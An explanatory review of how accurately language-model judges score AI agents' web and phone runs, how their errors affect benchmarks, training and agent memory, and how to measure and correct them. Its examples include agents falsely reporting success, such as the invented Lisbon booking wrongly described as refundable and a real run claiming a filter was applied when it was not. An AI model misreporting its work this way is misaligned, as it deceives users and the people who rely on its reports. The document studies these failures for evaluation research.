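# How reliable language-model judges are at scoring AI agents and what the agents remember

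## What a judge of agents does and where its verdicts go

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions in an environment, such as a web browser, a phone or a code repository. At each step it clicks, types or runs a command and receives the result, until it finishes or reaches its step limit. Developers increasingly use a second language model, the judge, to assess whether the agent completed the task. They prompt the judge to score the run and usually to explain the score in writing.

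In an invented example, a user asks an agent to book a double room in Lisbon for two nights from 14 May, for under €120 a night and with free cancellation. The agent opens a booking site, enters the city and dates, and sets the price filter. At step 6 it picks the cheapest room on the list, which has a non-refundable rate, and at step 9 it confirms the booking. The last page is a confirmation that shows the hotel, dates and price, but nothing about cancellation. The agent then tells the user that it has booked a room with free cancellation.

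The full record of such a run, called its trajectory, contains what the agent observed, its stated reasoning, its actions and its final reply. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) writes a web agent's trajectory as a sequence, T = {o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, …, oₙ}, where each o is an observation of the browser, each a is an action and each r is the reasoning behind that action. The run's outcome is whether the agent completed the task, regardless of what its reply claims. In the Lisbon run, the dates are right and the price is fine, but the agent failed the task because the user cannot cancel.

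### Three jobs

A judge's basic job is to score the outcome of an agent's run. Its verdict, the label it gives the run, is usually success or failure. Lù and colleagues also ask the judge whether the agent risked unintended side effects and whether it kept repeating the same actions. Others want a label on every step. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate a computer, the judge must identify the subgoal behind each step and decide whether that subgoal was feasible at that point and whether the step made progress. A run can have hundreds of steps and tens of subgoals.

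Failure attribution means identifying which agent caused a run to fail, and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a mistake as decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have made the run succeed, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to adjust. If a run has several decisive mistakes, the earliest counts as the cause. In the Lisbon run, choosing the non-refundable rate at step 6 was decisive. Pressing confirm at step 9 was also decisive, because the agent could still have gone back, but step 6 counts as the cause because it came first. The false reply at the end was a mistake but not a decisive one, since correcting it would not have made the room refundable. The paper's definition is meant for teams of agents; when there is only one agent, only the step needs to be identified.

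A judge's remaining job is to decide what an agent keeps in persistent memory, which is text that the agent saves after one task and retrieves in later ones. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the judge's verdict determines which of two instructions goes to the model that writes the lessons stored in this memory. The model has to explain why the approach worked if the verdict is success, or reflect on the cause and write down how to avoid it if the verdict is failure. The term "rationale" is used for both the explanation of a verdict and the lesson that results from it.

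These jobs depend on one another. If the judge mistakenly passes the Lisbon run, nobody looks for the step that went wrong, and the memory stores the run as a method to reuse instead of a warning.

### Why developers use judges at all

For the Lisbon task, a programmer could write a rule-based check, a program that tests the final state or answer against a fixed expectation. It would look up the reservation in the site's records, compare the dates and price, and read the cancellation terms. It would catch the error every time, but it would need access to those records, and the next task would need another program. WebArena, a widely used benchmark built on self-hosted websites, has 812 tasks, and Pan, Zhang and colleagues note in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (2024) that each has its own handwritten test.

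Rule-based checks have trouble with tasks that have more than one right result. As Lù and colleagues point out, an agent may find a different but valid listing, and a check that expects one particular listing will fail it. On the open web, the right answer may also change over time. For *WebVoyager*, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) wrote 643 tasks on live sites such as Amazon and Google Flights but could give a stable reference answer for only 22.3% of them. The rest were open-ended, had too many correct answers to list, or depended on changing information such as ticket prices.

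People can do all of this, but slowly. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), three experts checked the work of three coding systems on 55 tasks with a total of 365 requirements. The first pass took about 58 hours, and settling the experts' disagreements took another 28.5. A language-model judge with tools for inspecting the files took 97.7% less time and cost 97.6% less. Attributing failures is also slow for people. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failures for Zhang and colleagues, or about 27 minutes per failure, partly because they had to visit the websites to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

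A language-model judge can score every task of a kind with one prompt, including tasks the developer hadn't thought of when writing the prompt. The developer doesn't have to write a program for each task or have an expert spend hours grading, but gives up the certainty of a rule-based check.

### From chat answers to web pages

The practice began with chatbots. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They gave GPT-4 a question and two chatbots' answers and asked which was better. Its choices matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. They noted that model judges can work at scale and explain their verdicts in writing. They also found a weakness that matters for agents. Wrong answers could mislead GPT-4 even on maths problems it could solve when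 asked separately. With the default prompt, it accepted the incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials. Adding a reference solution to the prompt reduced this to 3 of 20.

Agents made judging harder because the judge now had to work from a series of actions and pages. In January 2024, He and colleagues used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to judge web agents from screenshots. Three months later, Pan and colleagues examined the accuracy of such judges more closely on web and phone tasks. Their main designs agreed with handwritten tests or human reviewers between 74% and 93% of the time. They also used the verdicts to improve the agents, which has been the focus of much of the later interest.

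*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from judges that produce a score in a single pass to judges that run code, search for evidence and inspect the environment. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) goes further by returning a verdict together with the checks behind it, in a form that a person can replay and dispute.

### One call to a judge

Most judging still consists of a single request to a language model. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write this as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the thing being evaluated, C is the context (mainly the prompt), ⊕ is the way the two are combined, P is the language model and E is the output, which can be a score, a label or a sentence.

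In *ReasoningBank*, for example, the judge is the same model as the agent, run at temperature zero. It receives the user's request, the trajectory, a detailed description of the final web page, and the agent's reply. It writes a line headed "Thoughts" and a line headed "Status", which must be success or failure. Its instructions divide tasks into three types: finding information, reaching a page, and changing something on a site. For the first type, the reply has to contain the information the user wanted. For the other two, the judge should base its verdict on the actions and the final page and ignore the reply.

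A hotel booking changes something on a site, so under these instructions the judge should give no weight to the agent's claim of free cancellation. That helps, but the final page doesn't mention cancellation, so the only evidence is at step 6. Ouyang and colleagues give the judge the agent's own thinking instead of the pages it visited, because the pages are too long. If the agent's thinking at step 6 mentioned only the price, the judge never sees the words "non-refundable".

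He and colleagues gave their judge a different rule. If the reply contradicts a screenshot, the judge should trust the screenshot. If the reply includes something the screenshots don't show, the judge should "choose to believe the content". Under this rule, a judge given the last few screenshots of the Lisbon run would probably write a rationale about correct dates and a confirmed room, then return SUCCESS.

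A third design tries to prevent this. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) give their judge the goal, each action with its web address and reasoning, the first and last screenshots, and a text outline of the final page. The judge answers four questions, on loops, side effects, how well the agent did the task and whether it succeeded. The question about success comes last so that the model has to consider possible problems before it decides. They also add a hint about what success looks like. In the Lisbon example, the hint might be that the reservation must carry a free-cancellation rate.

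All of these are prompted judges, which are general-purpose language models given written instructions that a developer can edit. Developers train a reward model, by contrast, on labelled examples or preferences to output a score, which they use mainly to train other models or select among their outputs. As *JudgeBench* (2024) describes, a reward model scores each response separately, and the one with the higher score is preferred. A prompted judge can compare two responses directly and usually explains its choice.

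### Where the verdict goes

If the judge passes the Lisbon run, how the developer uses the verdict determines how much harm that does and how long it lasts.

A judge's verdicts can determine an agent's reported success rate. In a benchmark of 643 tasks, judging one failed run a success raises that rate by 0.16 percentage points. A judge that is consistently lenient distorts it more. When He and colleagues had three models judge the same runs of their GPT-4o agent, the success rates were 54.9%, 55.5% and 64.1%, and the highest came from GPT-4o itself.

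An error of this sort lasts as long as people rely on the number, but it is the easiest to correct, because anyone who has kept the trajectories can score them again with a better judge. Lù and colleagues did something similar when they tried 12 judges on one saved collection of runs. Rescoring works only if the saved record contains the evidence. If only the last screenshot of the Lisbon run remains, no later judge can find the non-refundable rate either.

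Developers also use verdicts as a training signal, either to choose which runs a model should learn from or as the reward in reinforcement learning. Lù and Reddy had Gemini 3 Pro attempt 3,000 web tasks, used the same model as judge, and kept the 2,322 runs that passed. A much smaller model trained on those runs completed 41.5% of the WebArena test tasks. It completed 37.0% when trained on nearly all the runs, including failures. The filtering, though imperfect, added about 17 completed tasks out of 381.

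The filter's quality seems to matter too, though the evidence is weaker. Removing the hints from the judge's prompt flipped 21.3% of its verdicts. With training sets of equal size, the student model scored 37.8% when the judge had hints and 35.4% when it didn't, a difference of nine tasks.

If the Lisbon run passes such a filter, each of its steps becomes an example to imitate, including the choice at step 6. One bad booking among thousands of examples probably changes little, but no one can locate its effect inside the trained model. Deleting the run from the dataset afterwards doesn't change a model already trained on it, so the error lasts until the developer retrains or replaces the model. A false failure does less harm here, because it only removes a good run from the dataset.

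Some stored lessons are meant to be short-lived. Pan and colleagues used their judge in Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes a reflection on a failed attempt and then retries the task. If the judge wrongly marks an attempt as a success, the agent stops trying, but the harm is limited to that task.

Persistent memory carries the lesson into other tasks. After the Lisbon run, a model might write that the way to book a hotel is to filter by price, take the cheapest rate and confirm. *ReasoningBank* retrieves lessons by comparing the new request with old ones, and by default it uses only the most similar past task. When the next user asks for a refundable room in Porto, the Lisbon lesson may be the only advice the agent gets. However, the agent is instructed to discuss whether each lesson applies before acting on it, so it could still set this one aside.

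False failures also matter here because *ReasoningBank* stores lessons from failed runs too. If the judge wrongly fails a correct booking, the stored lesson can be a warning against a method that works.

Stored lessons are readable, so a person who finds a bad one can delete it without retraining anything. Until someone does, it stays in the memory, because Ouyang and colleagues add new lessons without pruning old ones. They did this to keep the experiment simple, and they leave merging and forgetting to later work. If the Porto run follows the recipe, ends in another non-refundable room and the same judge marks it a success, the memory may gain a second entry with the same advice.

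## How to test a judge against known answers

To test a judge, a developer needs runs whose outcomes are already known. The judge scores the runs, and the developer counts where its verdicts differ from the known outcomes, then calculates every measure of accuracy from those counts. The hard parts are determining the true outcomes and choosing a measure that suits the judge's intended use.

### Where the known answers come from

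Most tests rely on expert labels. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had nine graduate students label 931 runs by phone agents. Two to four students labelled each run independently, using a video of the screenshots and a step-by-step view of the agent's actions and reasoning. Pairs of labellers agreed on the outcome 88.4% of the time, close to the 89.3% that Lù and colleagues measured on part of their web runs. The students settled disagreements by discussion. If labellers err independently, 88.4% agreement means that each mislabels about 6% of runs before discussion.

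Experts can also miss the same evidence as the judge. An expert who looks only at the last page of the Lisbon booking will pass it, and the test will count the judge's mistaken pass as correct. Lù and colleagues let their experts open the website when the screenshots weren't enough.

Rule-based checks avoid this problem, but they can be too strict. Wang and colleagues reported that a built-in checker was 94.6% accurate on one set of phone tasks. On Lù and colleagues' web tasks, the checks passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful, so a perfect judge scored against those checks would appear to be wrong about the other 44.1%.

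A tester can also take correct runs and break them on purpose. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) made one edit at a known step in scripted customer-support runs, so every faulty run had an exact label and a correct original for comparison. But real agents fail differently. A judge told to check every step caught 44 of 50 runs that Mohammadi had cut short. When a language model drove the agent, 13 of 60 runs stopped too early, and the same judge caught only six of those.

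### Which runs to label

The labelled runs should resemble the ones the judge will score later. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, advise including outputs from several models, because a judge may be biased for or against particular ones. The test should exclude runs that the developer used to tune the judge's prompt, because the judge will look more accurate on them than it is.

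The sample also needs enough successes and failures. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, 200 randomly chosen runs will contain about ten successes, too few to tell how often the judge recognises a success. A tester can add more successes, but this changes some of the measures below.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose a judge passes 80% of successful runs and fails 85% of unsuccessful ones. It scores 1,000 runs, of which 300 succeeded.

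| | Run succeeded | Run failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict: success | 240 true positives (TP) | 105 false positives (FP) | 345 |
| Verdict: failure | 60 false negatives (FN) | 595 true negatives (TN) | 655 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The success rate from the judge's scores is 34.5%, when the true rate is 30%. If the judge scores another 1,000 runs, from a weaker agent that succeeded only 100 times, the same error rates give 80 true positives, 20 false negatives, 135 false positives and 765 true negatives.

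| Measure | Formula | 300 successes | 100 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all runs | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 69.6% | 37.2% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 85% | 85% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) | 0.62 | 0.43 |

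Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Precision is the share of success verdicts that are right, recall is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It equals (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of runs on which verdict and label agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each is "success". In the first case, pₑ is 0.345 × 0.3 + 0.655 × 0.7 = 0.562, so kappa is (0.835 − 0.562) / (1 − 0.562) = 0.62.

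The judge is equally good in both cases, yet in the second its accuracy rises and its precision falls by almost half. Accuracy rises because the judge scores failures correctly slightly more often than successes, and there are now more failures. Precision falls because the 900 failures produce 135 false positives, while there are only 80 true positives. A judge that marked every run as a failure would have an accuracy of 90% here.

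A judge's published precision, the share of its success verdicts that are right, is of little use without the base rate, the share of runs that actually succeeded. In Wang and colleagues' data, the base rate ranges from 13.7% to 88.6%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Their most accurate judge had a precision of 87.6% across all runs, where the base rate was 52.8%. If its recall and specificity were the same on the weakest agent's runs, where the base rate was 13.7%, only half of its success verdicts would be right.

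### Which measure suits which use

Precision is a suitable measure when a system keeps only the runs a judge passes, such as when choosing training examples or storing methods in memory. Lù and colleagues made it their main measure for this reason. Precision must be calculated at the base rate of success expected in use. Recall matters more when successes are rare and losing one does serious harm, or when wrongly failing a run would add a needless warning to an agent's memory. For a judge that looks for faults, recall is the share of real faults it flags. Specificity is the share of failed runs that a judge correctly rejects.

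When a judge is used to compare two agents, the difference it reports in their success rates is the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, which is recall + specificity − 1. In the example J is 0.65, so the true gap of 20 points between the two agents shrinks to 13 (34.5% against 21.5%). Collot and colleagues therefore recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, which ranks them in the same order as J. They compare two judges on 1,000 items, 8.3% of them positive. The first has recall 0.76 and specificity 0.85, and the second has 0.57 and 0.92. The second judge scores higher on accuracy and F1, but the first preserves more of the difference between models. The second might still be the better choice for filtering, because its precision is 0.41 against 0.32.

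Wang and colleagues used 30 judges to test how well each measure predicted a judge's ability to reproduce the human ranking of 24 agents. F1 and balanced accuracy both predicted this well, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.87, but precision did not (0.00). F1's small lead is weak evidence against Collot and colleagues, because successes and failures were almost equally common in this data. When successes are rare, F1 can mislead because it ignores true negatives.

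The evidence on training is more limited. Wang and colleagues trained agents using rewards from two judges, both 88.8% accurate. When they compared the best version of each agent, the one trained with the more precise judge scored 42.6% on the easier tasks and the other scored 39.9%. The final versions tied on the full set of tasks.

Kappa is for comparing two raters when neither one's answers are known to be correct. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 between a judge and human labellers on 90 items, and 0.76 between the humans, so the judge agreed with the humans on those items nearly as well as they agreed with each other. Collot and colleagues see no reason to correct for chance agreement, as kappa does, once the true answers are known. Kappa also changes with the base rate, as its fall from 0.62 to 0.43 shows.

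### Correcting a reported success rate

If a developer knows a judge's recall and specificity, simple algebra recovers the true success rate from the reported one. Call the true rate θ, the reported rate p, the recall r and the specificity s. Success verdicts come from real successes that the judge passes and from real failures that it wrongly passes:

p = rθ + (1 − s)(1 − θ) = (r + s − 1)θ + (1 − s)

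Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

or, in words, true rate = (reported + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it this way and credits Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, (0.345 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.65 = 0.30 for the first agent and (0.215 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.65 = 0.10 for the second. Both are correct.

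The same algebra shows that an uncorrected judge overstates low success rates and understates high ones, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out when the true success rate is (1 − s) / (2 − r − s), which is 42.9% for this judge.

The formula needs a recall measured on the same unit as the reported rate. For example, if a judge catches 20% of faulty runs and flags none in 1,000 runs, at most about 1.5% of those runs are faulty. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a production judge that caught about a fifth of known fault patterns, but its reported rate counted turns of conversation, so no such limit follows. The paper argues that when such a judge reports no faults, the true fault rate could be anything, which would be too strong if the recall were known for individual runs.

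### When the judge treats agents differently

The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on every agent. Suppose a second agent succeeds only 25% of the time, compared with 30% for the first, but writes more convincing final replies, which lower the judge's specificity on its runs to 0.75. The judge reports a 38.75% success rate for the second agent. Correcting this with the first agent's error rates gives 36.5%, against 30% for the first agent. The correction has widened the worse agent's false lead from 4.25 to 6.5 points, because it divides the difference between the reported rates by J, which is less than 1.

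*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which a judge ranked two models in the wrong order. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting the scores with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

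Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. A method called PPI++ starts from each model's human-labelled accuracy and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine it. It correctly identified which model was ahead, but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true one. With a judge this poor, adding human labels helps more than improving the formula.

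Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and reporting the difference with its interval. A large difference rules out using the same error rates for each model, but a small one doesn't show that sharing them is safe. On maths questions, the difference in J was compatible with zero, yet correcting with shared error rates still produced a high-confidence gap of 8.9 points between models whose true difference was 0.3 points.

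### How many labels are enough

Recall and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of labelled runs, and their uncertainty carries over into the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give its variance as approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² s(1 − s)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r + s − 1)²

where n is the number of runs the judge scored, m₀ the number of labelled failures and m₁ the number of labelled successes. With 1,000 scored runs and 100 labels of each kind, the corrected rate in the first example is 30% with a 95% margin of about 9.5 points either way. The uncorrected rate seems far more exact, at 34.5% give or take 2.9 points, but that range leaves out the true rate. Scoring more runs hardly helps. Even with an unlimited number, the margin would still be 8.4 points, because the labels are what limits it.

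Most of the remaining uncertainty here comes from the labelled failures, so the next labels should go to failed runs. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten runs of each kind first, then dividing the remaining labels based on the results. In one of their examples, 200 labels give an interval less than ten points wide. But the corrected rate in that example is zero, and they cut the interval off at zero, which makes it narrower, so most developers should expect to need more labels.

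Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of runs on different tasks. Wang and colleagues had 931 runs of only 289 tasks. To get confidence intervals that account for this, they repeatedly drew tasks at random, each with all its runs, and recalculated the measures each time.

A perfect score on a small sample needs the same caution. One of Mohammadi's judges raised no false alarms on 100 intact runs, but its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of runs in actual use were faulty, anywhere from 55% to 100% of its alarms could be correct.

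### Judging the same run twice

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same answers. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges compare the same chatbot answers ten times at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. Depending on the judge, between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped. For the main judge, the flips mostly averaged out, and the set of top-ranked models was the same every time. Averaging doesn't help when each verdict decides what an agent stores in memory from one run.

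Judges change their verdicts more often when the answers are similar in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated 29 such comparisons 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50. The judges were small, older models at a temperature of 1, and the order of the answers changed at random between repeats, so the 13.6% is probably high for a judge that scores one run at a time.

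For agents, *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) reports fairly stable scores across repeated judging, with Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, above 0.70 on nearly every criterion. Updating the software around a judge can change its verdicts more than repeated judging does. Mohammadi reran a judge that saw only the request and the final reply, keeping the same model and instructions but using a newer version of the program that runs the model. The judge gave the same verdict on just 289 of 400 runs, while a judge that checked every step gave the same verdict on 392.

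Running a judge several times reduces only random error. Mohammadi also took a majority vote over three verdicts from the step-checking judge. The vote missed 42 runs in which the agent had promised something it hadn't done, and in 32 of these, none of the three verdicts had flagged the problem.

### When the labellers disagree

Experts sometimes disagree because the task allows more than one reasonable answer, not because someone was careless. Suppose the Lisbon room had cost €118 plus a €4 city tax. One expert might pass the booking and another fail it, and both readings of "under €120" would be reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) separate three causes of disagreement: differences of interpretation, lapses of attention, and instructions that force a labeller to pick one answer when two are acceptable. When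 they chose a judge for rating toxic comments by the usual test against a single correct label, it performed 34% worse than the one they chose by allowing for several acceptable answers. For agents, a simple remedy is to let labellers mark a run as ambiguous and to report those runs separately.

Ordinary labelling mistakes also distort the measures, especially for the rarer outcome. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong at random. The judge from the example, whose true recall is 80%, would appear to have a recall of 73% if 300 of 1,000 runs succeeded, but only 59% if 100 did. In the second case, nearly a third of the runs labelled as successes are really failures. The judge correctly fails most of these, but each one counts as a missed success, which lowers its measured recall.

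### Why two judges can agree and both be wrong

Labels are expensive, but a second judge is not a reliable substitute for them, because judges tend to be wrong on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time.

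Kohli estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly finds that ten other judges were worth about 3.5. It also finds that mixing model families or prompt styles did not remove the shared errors.

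The effect is large even with two judges. In the example with 100 successes, 37% of one judge's success verdicts are right. If a second judge with the same recall and specificity made independent errors, 76% of the runs that both passed would be real successes. With errors correlated as strongly as Kohli found, only about 52% would be. Agent judges may share even more errors when they receive the same evidence. For example, two judges that see only the last page of the Lisbon booking will probably both pass it.

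## How accurately judges tell success from failure

In April 2025, Lù and colleagues published the first benchmark of judges for web agents, and it remains the baseline for later results. It contains 1,302 runs by agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The 351 tasks come from five older benchmarks. WebArena and VisualWebArena use self-hosted shops, forums and similar sites, and VisualWebArena's tasks depend on images. AssistantBench uses the open web. WorkArena and the harder WorkArena++ use ServiceNow, a platform for office work such as IT requests. Six experts labelled the runs, but only the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs got a second labeller. On those runs, the labellers agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

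AgentRewardBench tested 12 judges on 1,106 of its runs. Two followed the design of Pan and colleagues. A third, NNetNav, summarised the change from each page to the next and rated the run from 1 to 5. The other nine were versions of the paper's own simpler judge, which read the agent's actions and reasoning and the last page, either as a screenshot or as a text outline.

The judges' precision ranged from 52.5% for NNetNav to 69.8% for GPT-4o reading the text outline. Recall was higher, between 71.5% and 89.8%.

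About 30% of the runs that the best judge passed had actually failed. The published rates imply that the experts counted about 295 successes among the 1,106 runs, and that the judge passed about 351 runs, of which 106 had failed. Those 106 make up just under 10% of all runs and 13% of the failed ones. The judge also rejected about 50 real successes, so roughly 86% of its verdicts were right. That might be acceptable to a developer who only wants a success rate, but if the developer stores every passed run as a method to reuse, about three in ten stored methods will come from failed runs.

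The GPT-4o judge was much more accurate on WorkArena, with 94.6% precision and 94.6% recall, than on WorkArena++, with 63.0% precision and 55.8% recall. Agents succeeded on 58% of WorkArena runs but only 15% of WorkArena++ runs. This difference explains part of the fall in precision but can't explain the fall in recall, so the longer WorkArena++ tasks must also have been harder to judge.

### Judges and rules err in opposite directions

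The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had 83.8% precision and 55.9% recall. These rates work out to about 162 wrong verdicts, close to the GPT-4o judge's 156. About 130 of the rules' errors were successful runs marked as failures, whereas two-thirds of the judge's errors were failed runs marked as successes. In one WebArena task, the agent has to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepts only the park's exact name, so an agent that names Acadia National Park in a full sentence fails.

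On WebArena, the two methods moved every agent's reported success rate in opposite directions:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

Claude completes more than half of these tasks, but under the rules it fails more than two-thirds. The size of the errors also varies by agent. The judge overstated Qwen's success rate by 19 points but GPT-4o's by only 8. Both the judge and the rules ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, although the experts rated GPT-4o 9 points higher. On WorkArena++, however, the judge understated the success rates of GPT-4o and Llama.

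### How a judge comes to pass a failed run

Lù and colleagues read through the GPT-4o judge's mistakes and described four common types.

The first is a grounding mismatch, in which the agent misreads the page and the judge accepts the misreading. A user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row but wrote in its reasoning that it had found the right one, an energy drink. The judge had no screenshot to check this claim against and passed the run.

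Misleading reasoning is similar, but here the agent had signs that something was wrong. In one example, a user wanted a list filtered by a unique ID. After several failed attempts, the agent wrote that it had succeeded, although no filter was active. The judge repeated the claim in its rationale.

Judges also miss details of the instruction. In one run, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent put Cocoa Puffs in the cart and stopped, and it correctly reported that the cereal was in the cart. The judge wrote that the agent had purchased the cereal and marked the run as a success.

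Finally, a judge can misunderstand what an action does. One agent was asked for the shortest driving time between two places in Pittsburgh. It found the page with the answer but, instead of replying, used the action that declares a task impossible. The judge noted that the time was on the screen and ignored the agent's incorrect final action.

More evidence could have prevented the first two errors, where the judge relied on the agent's account of what had happened. It wouldn't have prevented the cereal error, because the judge already had all the information it needed. The judge could get the Lisbon booking wrong for either reason. It may not be given the words "non-refundable", or it may be given them and fail to account for the user's request for free cancellation.

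### Phone agents, and successes that judges miss

In all four cases, a judge passed a failure. Wang and colleagues also studied the reverse error, in which a judge fails a success, using the 931 phone runs from the previous section. They combined six judging methods with five models to make 30 judges, whose accuracies ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%.

The most accurate judge used Gemini 3 Flash with the simplest method, which gives the judge the request, the list of actions and up to 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run. Its precision was 87.6% and its recall 96.3%. GPT-5-mini did almost as well with the same method, at 90.8%. The least accurate judge also used GPT-5-mini, but it received only the last screen and its text outline. Of the runs it passed, 90.5% had succeeded, but it missed 38% of the successful runs.

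More elaborate methods did not reliably improve accuracy. One that splits the task into required states and checks each in turn was between 78.1% and 83.7% accurate. Across all 30 judges, the choice of method explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of model explained 21%. The method's share was larger mainly because two methods did poorly. Without those two, the model explained 49% and the method 11%.

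To find the hardest cases, Wang and colleagues looked for runs that at least four of the five existing methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini there were 48 such runs, 30 of them successes that the judges rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL there were 78, 71 of them failures that the judges passed. Only 22 runs were on both lists.

The causes of the errors also differed. With GPT-5-mini, the most common cause was that the judges relied on the last screen when the agent had completed the task at an earlier step (12 runs). In nine runs the judges did not recognise a valid end state, and in seven the change left no visible trace. With Qwen, the judges overlooked a condition of the task in 27 runs, such as the word "nearest" in a request for a car park, and accepted partly finished work in another 27. Of the earlier examples, the Lisbon room would count as an overlooked condition and the cereal as partly finished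 work. Both models sometimes passed a screen that only looked right.

Replacing the model behind a judge may therefore change the kind of errors the judge makes, even if its accuracy stays about the same, and the old measurements of recall and specificity no longer apply.

### What the errors do to rankings and training

Wang and colleagues calculated success rates for 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, once from human labels and once from each judge's verdicts. The Gemini judge's rates were off by 6.4 percentage points on average, and its ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.97. Other judges ranked some agents as many as 13 places higher or lower than the human labels did.

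Judges with similar accuracy can differ widely in how well they rank agents. A judge built on Qwen was 80.1% accurate and very lenient. The success rates it gave agents were off by 17 points on average, but because it was lenient to most of them, its ranking still had a correlation of 0.92 with the correct one. A judge built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 79.0% accurate and too strict. Its average error was slightly smaller, at 15 points, but its ranking correlation was only 0.69. The Qwen judge would be tolerable for choosing between agents but useless for reporting how often they succeed.

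In the training experiment, the same 7-billion-parameter agent learned from four sources of reward: a rule-based check and three judges. At its best, the agent trained with the rule-based check completed 54.6% of the easier tasks. With a judge that was 92.2% accurate, it completed 45.4%, more than with either of the two less accurate judges compared in the previous section. The order was the same on the full set of 116 tasks, with completion rates from 36.8% down to 26.4%. The rule-based check's lead is probably exaggerated, because the same check also scored the final test. This bias doesn't apply to the comparison among the three judges, but one experiment with three judges can't establish how much each point of accuracy improves the agent.

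### Newer models on the web runs

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, reused 292 of the labelled runs from the web data to test current models as judges. Of these runs, 32% were successful. Each judge gave a probability that the run had succeeded, with 50% as the threshold for a pass.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 0.874 |
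| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 0.918 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% | 0.933 |

All four judges exceeded 70% precision, which no judge reached in 2025, but they were tested on a smaller, different set of runs. Opus passed only 56 runs, 50 of them correctly, so its precision could be between about 79% and 95% given sampling error alone.

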